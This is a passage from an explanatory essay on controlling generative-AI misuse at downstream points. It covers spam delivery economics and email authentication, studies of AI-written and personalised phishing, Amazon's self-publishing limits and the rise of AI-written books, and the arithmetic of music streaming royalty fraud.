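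In the invented scheme, generation costs $0.001 per item and distribution costs $0.01. The scheme loses $0.003 per item if the filter stops 60% of items, but makes $0.001 per item if varied wording reduces that share to 40%. Cheaper generation can therefore also raise revenue by helping more items get past the filter. The table leaves out this effect because its four rows hold revenue fixed.

Model companies could help downstream gatekeepers by marking what their models produce. Anderljung and Hazell favour such measures because they barely affect lawful users. One such mark is a watermark, a statistical pattern that software can detect but readers cannot. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an abuser can switch off the watermark in an open model, or use an open model to reword marked text. Detection without a watermark was poor when both works appeared. OpenAI's classifier caught 26% of machine-written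 text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. As with curl's bug reports, even perfect detection of machine-written text would not separate misuse from lawful use.

### Going elsewhere

How long these controls keep working depends on what a blocked actor can do instead. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that platforms and fact-checkers share digital fingerprints of known fakes, so that if someone moves to another platform, it can already detect the image. This makes old fakes harder to reuse, but it does less against someone who can generate a new one for a fraction of a cent. An account, an audience and payment arrangements are harder for that person to replace than the image.

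The sixth premise is usually harder to satisfy upstream, because a user who loses a hosted account can switch to an open-weight model. *AI security policy* therefore calls it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models and recommends focusing on downstream effects, though it says that preventing the distribution of malicious content is also difficult. On this premise, downstream control is better only where users would find it harder to replace a shop, host or bank than a model.

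### When one success is enough

The profit condition assumes that an abuser needs repeated successes. Suppose a control stops 99.9% of attempts. A spammer who sends 1,000 messages gets about one through and, at the invented prices, spends $11 to earn two cents. An attacker who needs only one success and can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting it. The damage may be limited if that success is a stolen password, but a control that makes spam unprofitable is far too weak if the success is a biological weapon.

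Narayanan and Kapoor answered in 2024 that information about pathogens was already online. They argued that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the pathogen, and that society can control all of these without touching AI models. The claim about information has since become weaker. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) quotes OpenAI's finding that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The physical steps are still necessary, but more people may be able to attempt them.

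Anderljung and Hazell would restrict the capability itself when the harm is large, later defences are insufficient and a targeted restriction exists. Toner accepts that one attack could be catastrophic but doubts restrictions can last, because any fixed level of capability soon becomes cheap. She would use the months or years before it spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. She supports modest delays to lengthen the buffer but warns that it may still be too short.

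Moving oversight downstream changes who pays for it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that the law has no tool to make AI developers bear their share. In 2023 they suggested higher taxes on AI companies to fund public defences. Liability can also give gatekeepers a reason to spend their own money. Anderljung and Hazell cite American credit card law, which encourages financial institutions to invest in security by letting customers challenge unauthorised charges above $50.

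## Message delivery: how email providers limit spam

Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, is the oldest test of the case for downstream control. Copying it cost almost nothing long before generative AI, because a spammer could write one advertisement and have a program send it to millions of addresses. Advertisers who use the post pay for every copy. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) puts the price of direct mail at $250 to $1,000 per thousand items and the retail price of sending spam at under $80 per million. Email providers could never rely on generation cost to limit misuse, so they have controlled delivery for decades instead.

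### What 350 million emails earned

Spammers rarely disclose their finances, so Kanich and colleagues obtained sales figures by joining Storm, a botnet, or network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. A few master servers sent orders to infected "proxy" machines, which relayed them to the infected "worker" machines that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight proxies. As orders passed through, they replaced the spammers' links with links to their own imitation sites, including an online pharmacy that looked real but accepted no payment details. Storm would have sent the same emails anyway, so the experiment added no spam.

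Over 26 days, the orders that passed through these proxies covered 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Visitors from about 10,500 internet addresses reached the imitation pharmacy, and 28 of them tried to buy something. Their orders came to $2,731.88, or just under $100 each. The break-even cost of delivery follows directly:

$2,731.88 ÷ 347.6 million emails = $7.86 per million emails.

A spammer who paid more than that to send a million emails would lose money even if he kept the full price of every sale. Most would have kept less, because pharmacies of this kind paid commissions of about 40 to 50% to whoever brought in the customer. A 50% commission lowers the break-even cost to $3.93 per million emails.

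At the highest quoted retail price, $80 per million emails, delivery would have cost about ten times the total revenue and twenty times the spammer's share. Finding one customer for a $98 order would have cost $993. The count of 28 sales is small, but even a 95% range of roughly 19 to 40 sales gives a break-even cost of only about $5 to $11 per million emails. Other products or campaigns might have sold better, and Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rate elsewhere. The imitation site also could not record repeat purchases or orders that would have failed at the payment stage.

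Someone who rented a botnet at retail prices could not have profited from this campaign. Storm kept sending it anyway, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that the botnet's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves. The campaign targeted nearly the same mix of email domains as Storm's efforts to infect new machines, and it used addresses harvested from computers that Storm had already infected. The owners' main delivery cost would have been maintaining the software, which the researchers guessed took the equivalent of two or three good programmers. The researchers estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5% of the network, so the whole campaign may have brought in around $7,000 a day before commission.

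Distribution cost determined who could make enough profit to stay in business. The profit margin appears to have been thin enough for better defences at delivery to matter. The pharmacies also needed banks to collect their customers' money, and those banks were a separate control point.

### Content filters

A content filter uses a message's text, links and attachments to determine whether it belongs in the inbox. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to the Storm botnet's address lists to see what arrived. Gmail delivered 0.0068% of the pharmacy emails to the inbox, Yahoo delivered 0.0017%, and Hotmail delivered none. A commercial filter from the security company Barracuda, on slightly more permissive settings than usual, let through 0.13%, about 19 times Gmail's share. One campaign is too little evidence to rank the products, but a difference of that size could decide whether a campaign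 is profitable.

Spammers responded to filters by sending more messages and making each one different. The Storm botnet's worker bots filled in templates with words and subject lines from lists, so every recipient got a unique email. The variation was crude, but it meant filters had to catch more than identical copies well before language models could write.

Google says its filters stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Kumaran (2023) reports in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. These figures imply that up to about 15 million a day still get through. Google has since added a language model trained on spam and phishing, which blocks 20% more spam than before, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024).

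### Sender blocklists

A blocklist records the numerical internet addresses of machines that have sent spam, so that mail servers can refuse their messages without reading them. Kanich and colleagues checked Storm's workers against one widely used list. Of the 40,864 workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% were on it at some point. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam. Half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half.

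Adding a machine to a blocklist usually reduced the share of its mail that got through, though some mail servers seemed to ignore the list. The larger weakness was that listed machines were cheap to replace. Blocklists had pushed spammers towards botnets because a botnet supplies machines with no record of abuse. The Storm botnet recruited machines by sending fake greeting cards and April Fools' Day messages that led people to download its software. CCIED's *Spamalytics* web page reports one infection for every 265,000 greeting cards and one for every 178,000 April Fools' messages. At the retail price of $80 per million messages, which the botnet's owners did not have to pay, recruiting a new machine would have cost between $14 and $21.

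### Authentication of the sending domain

Email was designed so that a sender can type any address into the "From" line. A filter that trusts mail from a well-known bank will therefore also trust a forger, unless it can check where the message came from. Providers use three standards for this:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
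- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which the recipient's provider checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the owner ask providers to reject failing messages, put them in the spam folder or take no action.

Authentication makes it hard for others to send mail under a domain's name, so a provider can judge the domain by its past behaviour even if its mail comes from thousands of machines. It doesn't show that the sender is honest, because a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate mail from it.

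Google and Yahoo made these standards compulsory for bulk senders from February 2024, as AWS's *An Overview of Bulk Sender Changes at Yahoo/Gmail* describes. Google permanently classifies a sender as a bulk sender once it sends about 5,000 or more messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts from one primary domain. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires these senders to use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and include a working one-click unsubscribe option in promotional mail. Google enforced the rules gradually at first, then tightened enforcement in November 2025, when it warned that messages that failed the requirements would face temporary or permanent rejection.

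Microsoft followed with a similar authentication rule for its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. Puneeth (2025), in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, announced the rule on 2 April 2025, and it took effect on 5 May. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* says that failing mail goes to the junk folder first. However, Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes a later decision to reject it outright, because neither senders nor recipients would understand why a message was in the junk folder. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains the error message that senders now receive, which confirms that Microsoft rejects mail for failing authentication.

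After Google began requiring some form of authentication from all senders in 2022, the number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received fell by 75%, according to Kumaran. For the 2024 rules, Google reported a further 65% reduction, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, and 50% more bulk senders following best practice. Valimail, which sells authentication services, repeats these numbers in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. The numbers show that senders complied, but not how much spam disappeared, because an honest newsletter that sets up DKIM reduces the count of unauthenticated messages just as a blocked forger does.

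The rules also block some legitimate mail. When someone forwards email from an old address to a new one, the forwarding server is usually not on the original sender's SPF list, so the message can fail the check. Google exempts forwarded mail and mailing lists from its matching requirement. In the comments under Microsoft's announcement, a customer who had used a forwarded address for over 20 years blamed the new rule for never receiving an email needed to open event tickets, though one complaint can't show how common such losses are. Microsoft said in the same comments that it had left business accounts out for now because their complex mail routes can break DMARC. For similar reasons, it accepts the weakest DMARC setting, with which senders ask providers to take no action against messages that fail.

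### Complaint thresholds

Google also counts how often recipients mark a sender's messages as spam. Bulk senders should keep this rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages, these limits are 5 and 15 complaints. A rate above 0.1% makes delivery to the inbox less likely. Above 0.3%, a sender also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

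This control relies on recipients to judge messages, and they complain about unwanted email even when it is fluent and original. It therefore works without anyone recognising how a message was written, but the sender must have something to lose.

A spammer could try to stay below the bulk threshold by dividing the mail among many domains. Sending a million messages a day to Gmail this way takes just over 200 domains. If each domain costs $10 (an invented price) and is useless after one day, the domains alone cost about $2,000 per million messages. If each lasts 30 days, they cost about $67 per million. Both figures are far above the $7.86 per million that Storm's pharmacy emails earned, though a fraud that earns more per message could cover the cost. Senders below the threshold still face content filters and blocklists.

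### The proposal to charge for each message

A more direct remedy would once again make every email take some effort to send. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer spend time solving a puzzle for each message. The recipient's computer would accept the message only with a valid solution.

In the best-known version, hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs the result through a function whose output looks random. It keeps changing the number until the output starts with enough zeros. Finding a solution takes many attempts, but checking it takes only one. Because the address is part of the puzzle, a spammer can't reuse a solution for other recipients. Someone who sends a few dozen emails a day would hardly notice the delay, while someone who sends millions would need many computers.

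In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that the average computer on the internet sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. They worked out a limit for spammers in two ways.

The economic calculation assumes that spammers buy their own machines. A machine cost about $1 a day to run, and a spammer might want another $1 in profit. Advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents per email and could afford to again, so 2,000 emails a day would cover both amounts. Limiting a machine to 2,000 emails a day requires puzzles that take 43 seconds each. This limit is 33 times the average legitimate volume. But spammers would choose fast machines, and even the best puzzles then available ran four times faster on some computers than on others, so the real margin was about eight times.

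The other calculation assumes that spammers steal computing time, as botnet owners do. People were receiving about 47 billion spam emails a day and 25 billion legitimate ones. To bring spam down to 1% of legitimate mail, the puzzles would have to limit spammers to 250 million emails a day. If spammers used a million hijacked machines, each machine could send only 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes. That limit is only about four times the number of emails an average honest sender sends.

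Such margins would be tolerable if everyone sent an average amount of email. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that most sent much less than the average while a few sent far more. The puzzles would have stopped 0.6% to 1.6% of customers from sending their normal daily mail, depending on how the limit was calculated. Many people also switch on a computer, send a batch of messages and switch it off again, so the scheme would have obstructed 5% to 13% of legitimate users when measured by the hour.

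The exact numbers are old, but the problem remains. A uniform charge has to be high enough to stop abusers yet low enough for the busiest honest sender to bear, and botnets let abusers pass the charge on to their victims. CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, reports that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable. It also describes a reply by Camp and Liu, who proposed combining the puzzles with a record of each sender's behaviour. Most computers never send mail directly, and one that suddenly starts is more than 95% likely to be sending spam. Charging according to reputation spares honest senders much of the burden, but the reputation system then does most of the sorting, as in the bulk-sender rules.

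### How much spam AI writes

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda to estimate how much spam now comes from language models. They studied unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The emails weren't labeled as human- or machine-written, so the team trained detectors to classify them. To measure how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing, the team tested them on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written.

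By April 2025, AI had written 51% of the spam in the sample, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but were no more urgent in tone than the others. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which suggests that spammers were testing which wording got past filters and attracted clicks.

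Barracuda thinks the better language probably helps messages evade detection. The study doesn't establish this, because its sample contains only emails that Barracuda had already identified as spam or attacks, so it can't show how many others got through. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors involved, was not alarmed by the 51% as long as the spam remained text.

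Google's figures also don't show filters becoming less effective overall. In the first month of the 2024 holiday season, 35% fewer scams reached Gmail inboxes than a year earlier, according to 9to5Google. Google was reporting on its own product, and the figure covers all scams, not just those written by AI. But the share of spam written by AI can rise sharply even as less spam reaches inboxes, because providers can use language models too. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives. A sample this small can't rule out a false-positive rate that is low but still matters to a provider handling billions of messages.

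### Copies, variants and personalised messages

Copying a message cost almost nothing even before language models. The models made it cheaper to reword a message and much cheaper to tailor one to its recipient, and delivery controls handle these two changes differently.

Rewording weakens any defence that relies on matching new messages to earlier ones. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* describes attacks in which even functionally identical files have different digital fingerprints, which reduces the value of blocklists and past sightings. Rewording is cheap because each version can go to many recipients. A hundred versions at three cents each would add $3 to the cost of a million emails. But domain reputation and complaint thresholds still apply, because the spammer has to send in bulk.

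Tailoring each email costs more, but it can make recipients more likely to click. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested this on 7,741 email addresses at a German university as part of its security training. Their software searched the web for each address, used locally run open-weight models to summarise what it found, and wrote an email to match. Searching and writing cost just under $0.03 per message. Of the people sent a tailored email, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with about 4% of those sent a generic one.

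Some of that difference probably arose because most of the generic messages went to staff about whom the search had found nothing. Click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% in small groups of staff who had public information but received a generic message anyway. Participants also knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which may have made them more careful.

A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each email did better, with 24.2% of recipients clicking. That is about 29 minutes of skilled labour per click, compared with 30 cents for the automated version. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* instead found that automated emails and those written by human experts each drew clicks from 54% of recipients. It also estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

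Three cents per email is still far too much for ordinary spam. A million tailored emails would cost $30,000 to write and would earn only about $24, even if tailoring tripled Storm's sales. If the price fell tenfold every year, the writing alone would still cost $30 after three years. Tailoring makes sense for an attacker who expects to earn far more from each success, for example by stealing a password to a company's network or persuading an employee to transfer money.

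Such an attacker can also avoid most of the controls that work against bulk spam. The university exercise involved fewer than 8,000 emails over two weeks, an average far below the 5,000 a day at which the bulk-sender rules begin. For the click test, the university exempted the sending server from its spam filter. When Czybik and colleagues exposed 3,949 of the emails to the filter, it flagged one. They attribute this to how closely the messages resembled ordinary correspondence. That was true whether a person or a model had written them, so the failure isn't specific to AI. A filter could have caught the campaign by its reused sender names, but only after someone had noticed the pattern.

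Links and attachments don't always reveal an attack either. In 2025, 18% of the malicious emails covered by Help Net Security were conversational, asking the recipient to reply or carry out a routine task. In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, the danger lies in a file or web page that a scanner can inspect, so the example doesn't cover these emails.

Czybik and colleagues therefore focus mainly on limiting what an attacker can do after someone clicks. Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password less useful, and restricting each employee's access limits the damage from any one compromised account.

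## Marketplace entry and ranking: self-published books

An online shop decides who may list a book and on what terms (entry), and where a listed book appears in search results, charts and recommendations (ranking). Ranking can also take account of sales, refunds and reviews, which the shop does not yet have when it decides on entry.

Amazon controls both entry and ranking for most of the e-book trade. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) cites an estimate that the company makes 68% of e-book sales worldwide. An author whom Amazon bans has no comparable marketplace to sell in.

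### Entry rules at Kindle Direct Publishing

Amazon introduced its disclosure rule for AI-generated content in September 2023, as Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform* reported. The rule still applies unchanged, according to Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), which compares 94 archived copies with the live page. Reimers and Waldfogel report that Amazon does not pass these disclosures on to buyers, so the rule can help readers only if Amazon acts on what authors tell it. The rule also depends on honest answers. When the curl project asked its bug reporters a similar question, they soon stopped answering honestly.

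Later that month, Amazon limited each account to three new titles a day. Publishers Weekly quotes the company as saying that it had not "seen a spike in our publishing numbers" and wanted to protect against abuse. Amazon expected the limit to affect very few publishers and let them apply for exceptions. It had limited new titles before, but according to the Authors Guild (2023), which represents American writers, it had never disclosed the number.

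A cap of three titles a day allows 1,095 a year, and hardly anyone publishes that many books, even with AI. Reimers and Waldfogel collected every e-book released in eight small subcategories, including world history and US travel. In the first version of their paper, they report that the tenth most prolific author there released about 20 books a year from 2015 to 2022 and just over 100 in 2025. Another author released 172 that year. These authors may have published in other categories too, but the one with 172 titles would have needed more than six times as many to reach the cap.

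Many of the new books come from people who publish only one or two. PPC Land's *Amazon's self-help market drowns in AI-generated content* describes an AI-detection company's study of 844 self-help books. About 88% of them came from authors who published only one in the three months studied. Some of those names may belong to the same person, but a cap on each account doesn't limit how many people publish. Reimers and Waldfogel count 1.76 million new e-books in 2023, 1.84 million in 2024 and 3.08 million in 2025, so the cap did not stop the growth.

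Since 21 September 2026, Amazon has limited each account to two new titles per format per week (Holloway, 2026, *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*). The previous limit, introduced in 2025, was ten titles. Two a week is 104 e-books a year, less than a tenth of what the 2023 rule allowed.

The new limit could affect the most prolific sellers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a romance author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year. One account would now need almost two years to publish that many. But the limit also slows honest authors and small presses with many older books to upload.

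A seller who wants to exceed Amazon's publishing limit can try to open extra accounts, which Amazon's terms forbid. At the 2023 limit, about 3,300 accounts could have supplied 300,000 new e-books a month; at the current limit, it would take about 35,000. The tighter limit gives sellers more reason to get around Amazon's identity checks, which makes those checks more important.

Holloway reports that Rakuten Kobo, a rival e-book shop, rejects 45% of the titles people try to upload. This reduces the number of new books much more directly than a cap few people reach, but the percentage alone does not show how many of the rejected books were honest work. Authors can also take their rejected books to Amazon.

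### Three times as many books, with fewer readers each

Reimers and Waldfogel wanted to know whether the extra books were any good. They drew a random sample of 331,360 e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025, taking about 160 from each of 30 categories every month. They weighted the sample to represent the roughly 10 million e-books released in that period.

The researchers measured a book's quality mainly by how many readers had rated it by April 2026. Older books had had more time to collect ratings, so they estimated how many each book would have six years after publication. In a separate set of sales data, the correlation between ratings and sales was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months. The number of ratings is therefore a reasonable guide to a book's popularity, but it doesn't measure accuracy or writing quality.

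New releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month before ChatGPT to more than 300,000 in late 2025. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022. These counts come from Amazon's search pages, which round the totals for large categories. Amazon said its internal figures did not show this much growth but would not share them, according to FlowingData's *Generated book slop* (2026). The number of self-published titles registered with Bowker, which issues ISBNs in the United States, rose by 38.7% in 2025, according to figures cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

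Reimers and Waldfogel also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It detected AI text in 23% of the e-books released in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. On average, these books received 61% fewer ratings than others released in the same category and month, and their growing share lowered the overall average. The number and popularity of books without detected AI text stayed about the same.

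Much of the difference in popularity comes from who uses AI. New authors and those whose earlier books had few readers were more likely to use it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to 35–40% of its original size. Banning AI text would therefore be a crude way for a shop to screen for quality.

### How readers can gain when the average book gets worse

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 new travel books a month, and 10% of them are worth reading. Later it receives 3,000 a month, and 5% are worth reading. The average book is worse, but there are now 150 good ones instead of 100. Readers gain if they can find the extra 50, because nobody has to read the other 2,850.

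Reimers and Waldfogel similarly found that the 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no more popular than before. But the book at any lower rank, such as the 500th, had more readers than the book at that rank had in the past.

To estimate what this was worth, they calculated consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay for them. Their model, a nested logit, assumes that each reader chooses between the available books and buying nothing. For N equally appealing books, their formula reduces to

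consumer surplus ∝ ln(1 + A × N^0.557),

where A measures how appealing each book is compared with buying nothing. The exponent is below 1 because a new book partly replaces books that readers would otherwise have chosen. Tripling the number of books multiplies N^0.557 by only about 1.84. Readers still gain from the increase unless A falls by more than 46%.

The estimated gain has changed as the researchers revised their work. The table compares the figures in the first version with those in *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the paper. Both sets of figures compare books released in 2023–2025 with those released in 2020–2022.

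| Books released in the later period | Change in consumer surplus, January 2026 | Change in consumer surplus, NBER summary |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as before, but at the later, lower quality | −13% | −13% |
| Actual number (6.7 million, up from 3.6 million) | +21% | +5% |
| Three times the earlier number, matching the peak monthly rate | +53% | +10% |

A revision in May 2026 estimated a slightly different quantity, the percentage that books with detected AI text added to the consumer surplus from each year's releases. The increase was 0.44% for 2023, 3.26% for 2024 and 7.23% for 2025. Under other assumptions about how easily one book replaces another, the 2025 figure ranged from 3.2% to 9.8%. The current version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the increase as modest in its abstract. The evidence therefore supports a small gain for readers, and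 the 53% in the first version no longer looks credible.

Even a small gain depends on assumptions that favour the new books. The May calculation assumes that AI does not affect the supply of human-written books. The formula also leaves out the effort of searching through a larger catalogue.

More seriously, the calculation counts all use as a benefit. If someone buys a health guide with invented advice and rates it, the rating raises the estimated surplus, even if following the advice makes the reader ill. A buyer who mistakes an imitation for a famous author's new book is also counted as having benefited. Low star ratings may reflect some of these disappointments, but the calculation uses only the number of ratings.

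Consumer surplus covers only readers, so it doesn't measure authors' income. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before ChatGPT have since released more books, so the influx of new books has not driven them out, but they may still be earning less from each one.

### AI text in 14,419 novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues took a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romances and thrillers, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They excluded books with almost no sales. They obtained the full text and daily sales figures for the remaining 14,419 books from a large publisher's market data.

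The researchers ran every chapter through Pangram, which divides text into short passages and labels each one. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram labelled more than 25% of its passages as something other than human-written, and as having light AI text if the share was above zero but no more than 25%.

In reported tests, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human-written texts and missed 0.14% of AI-written ones. If the 0.04% rate applied independently to each passage in a 200-passage novel, about 8% of human-written novels would have at least one passage wrongly flagged. Some books in the light category may therefore contain no AI text. But random errors at this rate would almost never push a human-written novel above 25%.

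Of the books in the sample, 20.0% had substantial AI text, 17.1% had light AI text and 62.9% had none. The 20.0% is well below the share Reimers and Waldfogel found for 2025, probably because this sample covers only fiction, goes back to 2023 and leaves out books that hardly sold. Books with substantial AI text made 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue, counting advance orders and roughly the first three months after release. Raising the threshold for substantial AI text from 25% to 50% reduced their share to 15.0% of books and 7.9% of sales. The share of sales from books with substantial AI text grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

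Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the new books are diluting the market. The number of books in their sample that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. That comparison exaggerates the effect because the sample contains no books released before January 2023, so older books accumulate in it over time, and they usually sell less than new ones. The catalogue grew 38.3-fold over those 13 quarters, but it would have grown 13-fold even if authors had released books at a constant rate.

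Comparing books over the same period after release avoids this problem. By that measure, revenue per selling book rose for 2024 releases but fell below its 2023 level for 2025 releases. It also fell for books with no AI text in seven of the eight genres, so the decline can't be due only to low-earning AI books lowering the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text appeared last and was least common. In that genre, revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35%.

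This is consistent with AI books taking sales from human authors, but genres differ in many other ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues present the link as an association. Their result is also compatible with readers benefiting, since they could have more choice and lower prices even while each author earns less.

The sales figures also show that a cap on new titles would not affect every high-revenue seller. The author name with the highest revenue from books with substantial AI text brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon's share, from eight books, which is too few for any plausible cap to affect.

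### How ranking treats the new books

Chakrabarty and colleagues could not see the signals that Amazon's search and recommendation systems use. They relied on sales rank, which shows how well a book sells but not how often Amazon displays it. Outsiders can therefore see which books sell but can only partly explain why.

Most mass-produced books receive almost no ratings. In the first version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel identified 36 authors who had first published in 2024 or 2025 and already had at least 50 books in the eight subcategories. One author's 456 books had received 37 ratings in total, and the other 35 authors' books had received none. A shop that ranks books by past sales or ratings will place such books low without having to detect AI text. It will also tend to place a good first novel by an unknown author low, much as employers on Freelancer.com favoured workers with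 established reputations.

Ranking by popularity does less to limit the visibility of AI books that people want to read. Chakrabarty and colleagues compiled weekly lists of the 25 best-ranked books in each genre from their sample. The share of new entrants to these lists with substantial AI text rose from almost zero to 31%. Books with no AI text held about 88% of the places in the genres and months with the least AI text, and about 63% in those with the most. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because a group that makes up less of the catalogue usually holds fewer of the top places.

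Reviews give buyers some warning. In the sample that Reimers and Waldfogel tested for AI text, books with it had an average rating of 4.22 stars, compared with 4.46 for those without. But a shopper comparing two books might not notice a difference of about a quarter of a star, and the first buyers of a new book have no reviews to read.

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription, changes the incentives again. Subscribers pay about $12 a month and can borrow roughly half of the e-books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample at no extra charge, so they risk only their time when they try an unfamiliar author. Amazon pays authors for these loans from a monthly fund, according to how many pages subscribers read. A book that nobody opens earns nothing from the fund, so authors can't make money from it just by uploading more filler.

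AI books that people read can reduce what other authors earn from Kindle Unlimited, because Amazon pays authors from a shared fund according to pages read. Suppose Amazon divides $1 million among 200 million pages, which pays half a cent per page. If AI books add another 50 million pages and the fund stays the same, the rate falls to 0.4 cents. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books with no AI text had a smaller lead over books with substantial AI text in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited. The lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in share of sales and 8.4 points smaller in share of revenue. The comparison involves only a few groups of genres, so it can't show that Kindle Unlimited caused the difference.

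Amazon could also use the disclosures it already collects to keep AI-generated books out of recommendations while leaving them on sale, as a music service can do with AI songs. But unless it could reliably detect undisclosed AI use, this would penalise only the authors who admitted using AI. Amazon promises to notify authors when it removes a book, but an author might never learn that a book had been left out of recommendations.

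### Impersonation and copycat titles

Some sellers avoid obscurity by attaching their books to someone else's reputation. Axios' *AI-generated books are infiltrating online bookstores* (2023) described machine-written books that used real authors' names. According to FlowingData, *New York Times* journalist Kashmir Hill found a generated biography of herself on Amazon. Paste's *Generative AI is Turning Publishing Into a Swamp of Slop* reports that the author of *LatinoLand* found a summary of her book listed directly below the original. The journalist Joseph Cox found a summary of his own book on sale for $4.99.

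Search can help sellers who imitate well-known books because customers are already looking for the name or title they copied. An imitation needs only to appear beside one well-known book, rather than compete with thousands of others as a generic travel guide does. It can also make money from a few confused buyers before bad reviews accumulate.

Entry checks don't easily catch the misuse of an author's name. Confirming a seller's identity doesn't establish whether the seller has the right to use the name on the cover, and a mismatch between the seller's name and the author's isn't suspicious in itself, because many honest authors use pen names. Amazon prohibits descriptions that mislead customers and content that infringes other people's rights. However, its specific ban on unauthorised summaries and study guides of copyrighted books applies only outside the United States, so American buyers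 may find summaries that the author never approved.

Amazon investigates books that people report, so authors whose names or work someone has copied must do much of the searching. They can recognise an imitation more easily than a general filter can, but they may have to keep searching because a seller can generate another one overnight. Closing the seller's account and withholding the royalties can do more to stop the seller than removing one title.

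Wrongly closing an account also does more damage than wrongly removing one book, because it can end an author's career on the largest e-book shop in the world instead of just stopping the income from that book. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) describes authors who lost their accounts, all their books and the royalties they were owed, with explanations too vague to understand. The article can't establish how often this happens.

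## Royalty payouts: music streaming fraud

Streaming fraud is the use of automated or paid-for plays to make a song look popular or to collect royalties on it. Like Kindle Unlimited, most music services pay their suppliers from a shared fund, so anyone who fakes plays can take a larger share. The services pay only after the plays happen, which gives them time to check whether the plays were real.

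### How a fake play takes money from other artists

The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the indictment in the first American criminal case of this kind, describes how streaming royalties are paid. A streaming service generally pays a percentage of its revenue into royalty pools. One pool goes to songwriters through organisations that collect royalties for them, and another goes to performers through record companies and the distributors that deliver their music to the services. Each person's payment depends on their share of all plays, and a single play often earns less than a cent.

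Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and it puts 70% of that money into a single pool. The subscribers play a million songs in total. A fraudster then opens ten accounts and has each play his own songs 20,000 times.

| | Without fraud | With fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | $10,000 | $10,100 |
| Royalty pool | $7,000 | $7,070 |
| Genuine plays | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
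| Fake plays | 0 | 200,000 |
| Royalty per play | 0.70 cents | 0.59 cents |
| Paid to other artists | $7,000 | $5,892 |
| Paid to the fraudster | $0 | $1,178 |

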